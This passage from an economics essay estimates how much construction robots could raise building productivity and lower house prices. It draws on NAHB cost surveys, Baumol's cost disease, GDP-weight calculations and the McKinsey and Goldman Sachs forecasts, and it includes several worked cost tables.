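The last column uses a logarithmic scale and assumes that manufacturing productivity stays constant. To reach the bottom row, robots would have to do all the direct work and 77 per cent of the supporting work. Some of that supporting work is hard to remove. Shahtaheri (2012), in *Setting Target Rates for Construction Activity Analysis Categories*, points out that people on a site must always spend some time communicating and planning.

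Productive time also leaves out waiting and walking. *What a Waste of Time* (Wandahl, Neve and Lerche, 2021) collected 474 case studies from the 1970s onwards and found that direct work averaged 43.6 per cent of all working time. If robots did all of it and nothing else changed, output per hour would rise to 1.8 times its current level, instead of 2.1 times. But definitions of direct work differed between studies, and the results had a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points. Within one standard deviation of the average, the multiple ranges from 1.4 to 2.5.

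Neither 1.8 nor 2.1 is a firm upper limit. A smaller crew would need less scaffolding and fewer tool deliveries, and would spend less time waiting for other people. But robots need people to set up, move and watch them. If robots create two hours of such work for every ten they save, automating all the direct work multiplies output per hour by 1.7 instead of 2.1.

The gap may be smaller than ninefold. Generous corrections for measurement error removed about 45 per cent of the difference in growth between the two sectors from 1987 to 2019. If the same were true of the whole period since 1950, the gap would shrink to about 3.3-fold. To close it, builders would still have to remove 70 per cent of their hours, which is more than they spend on all direct work.

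### How many trades would robots have to learn?

No single trade accounts for much of the cost of a house. Lynch (2025), in *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024*, reports the latest results of a survey by the homebuilders' association NAHB, in which building an average house cost $428,215:

| Part of the job | Cost | Share of construction cost |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, trusses and sheathing | $69,179 | 16.2% |
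| Excavation, foundations and concrete | $43,002 | 10.0% |
| Electrical wiring | $27,383 | 6.4% |
| Plumbing, except fixtures | $27,180 | 6.3% |
| Heating and air conditioning | $26,938 | 6.3% |
| Exterior wall finish | $24,450 | 5.7% |
| Cabinets and countertops | $19,056 | 4.5% |
| Roofing | $16,732 | 3.9% |
| Flooring | $15,388 | 3.6% |
| Drywall | $13,962 | 3.3% |
| Painting | $11,150 | 2.6% |
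| Permits, other official fees and design | $26,747 | 6.2% |
| Everything else | $107,048 | 25.0% |

The survey is a rough guide, with usable answers from only 41 builders. It also combines labour and material costs, so it can't show how many hours each trade works. Painting takes a lot of labour and cheap materials, while much of the cost of a roof is in the shingles.

Some kind of robot already exists for digging, bricklaying, drywall finishing and painting. Excavation and foundations, exterior walls, drywall and painting together make up 21.6 per cent of construction cost. Assuming for simplicity that labour is half the cost of every trade, robots that halved the labour in all four would remove about 11 per cent of the hours on the house and raise output per hour by 12 per cent. This estimate is generous because it assumes the robots can also pour foundations and fit siding.

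Wiring, plumbing and heating are harder to automate. Together they account for 19 per cent of the cost, and much of the work involves threading flexible or awkward parts through a frame that somebody else has built. If these three trades kept all their hours while robots did everything else, output per hour would rise only about fivefold. Builders can't match manufacturing's ninefold rise without automating some of this work too.

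The mix of costs may even be moving away from the jobs that suit robots. In NAHB's surveys, drywall fell from 5.5 per cent of construction cost in 1998 to 3.3 per cent in 2024, while installing the main pipes, wires and ducts rose from 13.4 per cent in 2013 to 19.2 per cent in 2024. Lynch warns against reading much into these changes, because different builders answer the survey each time.

### What would happen to house prices?

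Even a large saving in labour has a modest effect on the price of a house. Potter puts construction at around 60 per cent of the price of a new single-family home and labour at about half of construction cost. Labour is therefore about 30 per cent of the price, so halving labour costs with robots that cost nothing would make the house about 15 per cent cheaper. NAHB's *Government Regulation in the Price of New Homes* (2026) gives the average price of a new home as $499,500, so the saving would be about $75,000.

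Construction's share of the price varies. In NAHB's surveys, it was 48.1 per cent in 2007, when land was expensive, and 64.4 per cent in 2024. Halving labour costs would have cut the price by 12 per cent in 2007 and 16 per cent in 2024.

If free robots did all the work, the price would fall by only about 30 per cent, half as much as the real price of new cars has fallen since 1960. Materials limit the saving. Potter argues that lumber, drywall and concrete already come from efficient, high-volume factories and are about as cheap per pound as anything people make. Robots could make them somewhat cheaper by saving labour in sawmills and cement works, but those plants are already heavily mechanised.

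Robots on site would not directly reduce the cost of land, sales commissions or permits. NAHB, which campaigns for lighter regulation, attributes $131,734 of the average price to regulation, well above the $75,000 that would be saved if robots were free and halved labour costs. Builders might not pass on the whole saving. Where permits are scarce, landowners could take part of it by charging more for plots.

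### When labour productivity rises and TFP falls

Robots are not free, and their cost determines whether replacing labour makes construction more efficient. Suppose a house takes $100,000 of materials and 2,000 hours of labour at $50 an hour, and sells for $333,000. Robots remove 1,000 hours, but people spend 200 hours setting them up and supervising them. The house now takes 1,200 hours, so labour productivity rises by 67 per cent whatever the robots cost. TFP, which also counts the machines, depends on the rental:

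| Robot rental per house | Labour and robots together | Change in TFP | Change in house price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $60,000 | +67% | –12% |
| $30,000 | $90,000 | +11% | –3% |
| $40,000 | $100,000 | None | None |
| $50,000 | $110,000 | –9% | +3% |

The example ignores the builder's other equipment and assumes that buyers receive the whole saving or pay the whole extra cost. In the bottom row, output per hour rises sharply, but the builder uses $110,000 of labour and machinery to do what $100,000 of labour did before, so output per hour alone is a misleading measure of success.

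The bottom row resembles the ceiling-drilling job in Phoenix, where a robot would have saved labour but raised the cost. Such a robot doesn't make houses cheaper, but a builder might still have good reason to choose it, because it spares workers from drilling overhead or because there aren't enough workers to hire.

### Matching manufacturing's growth, or its level

Keeping pace with manufacturing is much easier than catching up with it. American factories have raised output per hour by only 0.5 per cent a year since 2019. Builders could match that rate for 25 years by cutting the labour hours in each building by about 12 per cent, little more than they would save by halving the labour in the four groups of jobs above. Matching the 3.7 per cent a year that factories managed in the 1990s would require a cut of 60 per cent over the same period.

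None of this would reduce the gap that already exists. If construction productivity grew by 2 per cent a year and manufacturing productivity stayed at 0.5 per cent growth, construction would need about 150 years to undo a ninefold divergence. If manufacturing also returned to 2 per cent, construction would never catch up.

Robots could well help bring about that return, since factories are easier places for them to work. Suppose they double output per hour on building sites and raise it by half in factories. The ninefold gap would then shrink to 6.75-fold, compared with 4.5-fold if factory output per hour had stayed the same. Better robots could even widen the gap while making builders more productive than ever.

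### Why lagging behind makes houses expensive

A widening productivity gap matters to buyers even if builders get no slower. The economist William Baumol explained why in 1967. In his model, which *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* summarises, wages in every sector rise with productivity in the fast-improving sector, so the slow sector's output becomes relatively expensive.

Suppose wages and productivity elsewhere grow by 2 per cent a year for 25 years, while a house still takes the same number of hours to build. The labour in the house becomes 64 per cent more expensive relative to other goods. If labour starts at 30 per cent of the price and the other costs keep pace with prices in general, the relative price of the house rises by about 19 per cent. If builders' productivity also grows by 2 per cent a year, the relative price stays the same, and it falls only if their productivity grows faster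 than that.

The evidence broadly supports Baumol. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus found that American industries with stagnant technology had rising relative prices and falling relative output from 1948 to 2001. Construction fits Baumol's theory in that its workers' pay has kept up with pay elsewhere while its measured productivity has fallen. Its price and productivity figures aren't entirely independent evidence, because statisticians use construction's price index to calculate its productivity. The theory also predicts that a stagnant sector will take a growing share of the economy, but construction's share of GDP has no long-run trend.

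Automation outside construction could therefore push up the cost of building. If robots and software raise productivity and pay in factories and offices while building sites change slowly, builders will have to pay more to keep their workers. The effect would reverse if automation reduced the demand for workers elsewhere, because people who lost those jobs could move into construction and hold its wages down.

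### What would faster construction be worth?

Construction is a small part of GDP, so even a large improvement would add only modestly to national productivity. Goolsbee and Syverson estimated what the decline has cost. They asked what would have happened if construction's labour productivity had grown by 1 per cent a year since 1970 instead of falling by 1 per cent, and multiplied the difference by construction's Domar weight, its gross output divided by GDP:

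*2 percentage points × 0.09 = 0.18 percentage points a year*

Over 50 years, that would have made output per worker in the whole economy about 10 per cent higher.

This estimate is probably too high, because the Domar weight suits productivity measured against all inputs, including materials. Goolsbee and Syverson's 1 per cent decline is in value added per worker, which excludes materials, so the matching weight is construction's share of GDP, which averaged 4.3 per cent. With that weight, the gain falls to about 0.09 percentage points a year, or a little over 4 per cent after 50 years.

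But both calculations leave out how cheaper buildings could help other industries. Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues modelled these links in *How Have Changing Sectoral Trends Affected GDP Growth?* (2019). When construction becomes less efficient, a machinery maker gets less factory space for its money and grows more slowly. Its machines then become more expensive, so its customers grow more slowly too. In their model, construction accounted for about three quarters of a percentage point of the postwar decline in annual GDP growth. Only a quarter of that was the direct effect of construction's own size, and the rest came through other sectors.

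A later version, *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends* (2022), puts construction's contribution higher, at roughly 1 point, all of it between 1950 and 1980. Trend GDP growth fell by nearly 3 points over the whole postwar period. These estimates cover changes in the growth of construction's workforce as well as its TFP, so they aren't directly comparable with Goolsbee and Syverson's.

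A rough comparison is still possible. If the direct effect is a quarter of the total, the full effect is about four times construction's share of GDP. The table shows what 2 points of extra productivity growth would then be worth:

| Method | Weight | Extra growth, percentage points a year | Gain after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction's share of GDP | 0.043 | 0.09 | 2% |
| Domar weight | 0.09 | 0.18 | 5% |
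| Share of GDP with effects on other sectors | 0.17 | 0.34 | 9% |

The bottom row is the least certain because it depends on the structure of the model, and because other industries would need years to put up the extra buildings and benefit from them. It also requires 2 points of TFP growth. If renting the robots cost as much as the wages they replaced, construction's labour productivity would rise by just as much, but the machinery maker's factory would not be any cheaper.

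### What do the forecasters expect?

McKinsey and Goldman Sachs have both published recent work on construction productivity, but neither says how much robots will raise it. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* says that large-scale use of humanoids on building sites may be a decade away, though recent advances could bring it forward. McKinsey expects the robots to support workers rather than replace them, and people to oversee the robots for the foreseeable future.

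The early jobs on McKinsey's list include preparing tools, cleaning up, unloading trucks and painting walls. All but painting are supporting work. If humanoids took over half of all supporting work and needed no supervision, they would remove about 24 per cent of productive hours and raise output per hour by 31 per cent. Spread over 20 years, that is 1.4 per cent a year, well above the 0.4 per cent that McKinsey reports for construction between 2000 and 2022 but less than half of the 3.0 per cent it reports for manufacturing.

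McKinsey lists pulling wires and installing pipes in tight spaces among the tasks robots might be able to do in ten or more years. If these tasks stayed manual, they would limit the gains from automating everything else, so whether robots learn them matters more than how soon robots can sweep floors. McKinsey doesn't estimate how many hours automating the listed tasks would save.

Goldman Sachs looks at past growth instead. Its economist Elsie Peng estimates that technology contributed 0.8 percentage points a year to construction productivity growth. If robots had raised that to 1.3 points, the top of the range for other industries, productivity growth would have been –0.1 per cent a year rather than –0.6. For productivity growth to reach 2 per cent with nothing else changing, technology would have to contribute 3.4 points a year, more than two and a half times the top of that range.

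Peng calculates that, with accurate price indexes, measured construction productivity would have fallen by 0.3 per cent a year between 1990 and 2024, instead of 1.0 per cent. Even then, to close the gap, robots would have to raise productivity in construction far more than half a century of computers, software and chemicals has raised it in any other industry.

### Would general-purpose robots be different?

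Drywall, power tools and roof trusses all saved labour, yet construction costs kept rising. Potter cites that record as a reason for caution about new technology, but he writes that inexpensive robots could in theory greatly improve productivity and reduce costs if they could automate large portions of the work.

The case for optimism is that general-purpose robots, unlike those inventions, could do many different jobs. A nail gun speeds up only nailing, so it can't save more than the small share of hours spent nailing. A robot that could learn any job on the site would not have this limit, and it would spend less time idle.

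This answers part of Potter's objection. Improving one task at a time could only save a little, so the record of drywall and power tools is weak evidence about a machine that can do nearly everything. But costs also rose because builders' wages rose and houses improved, and a versatile robot wouldn't prevent either. It would also have to be cheap, which versatility doesn't guarantee.

Suppose such a robot costs $60,000 a year, including repairs, and works 3,000 hours, or $20 an hour. It replaces workers who cost $50 an hour, and its supervisor costs $50 an hour too. The result depends on how fast it works and how many robots one person can watch:

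| Robot's pace compared with a worker's | Robots per supervisor | Human hours per hour of work replaced | Cost per hour of work replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 | 0.5 | $65 |
| Half | 10 | 0.2 | $50 |
| Equal | 4 | 0.25 | $32.50 |
| Equal | 10 | 0.1 | $25 |

The robot has the same skills and rental in both rows. In the top row, output per hour of human labour doubles on the work the robots do, but the work costs 30 per cent more than before. In the bottom row, output per hour rises tenfold and the cost halves. The first general-purpose robots on building sites will probably be closer to the top row, since Jang and colleagues' robot was far slower than a person. Faster software would speed them up, and if they made fewer mistakes, one person could watch more of them.
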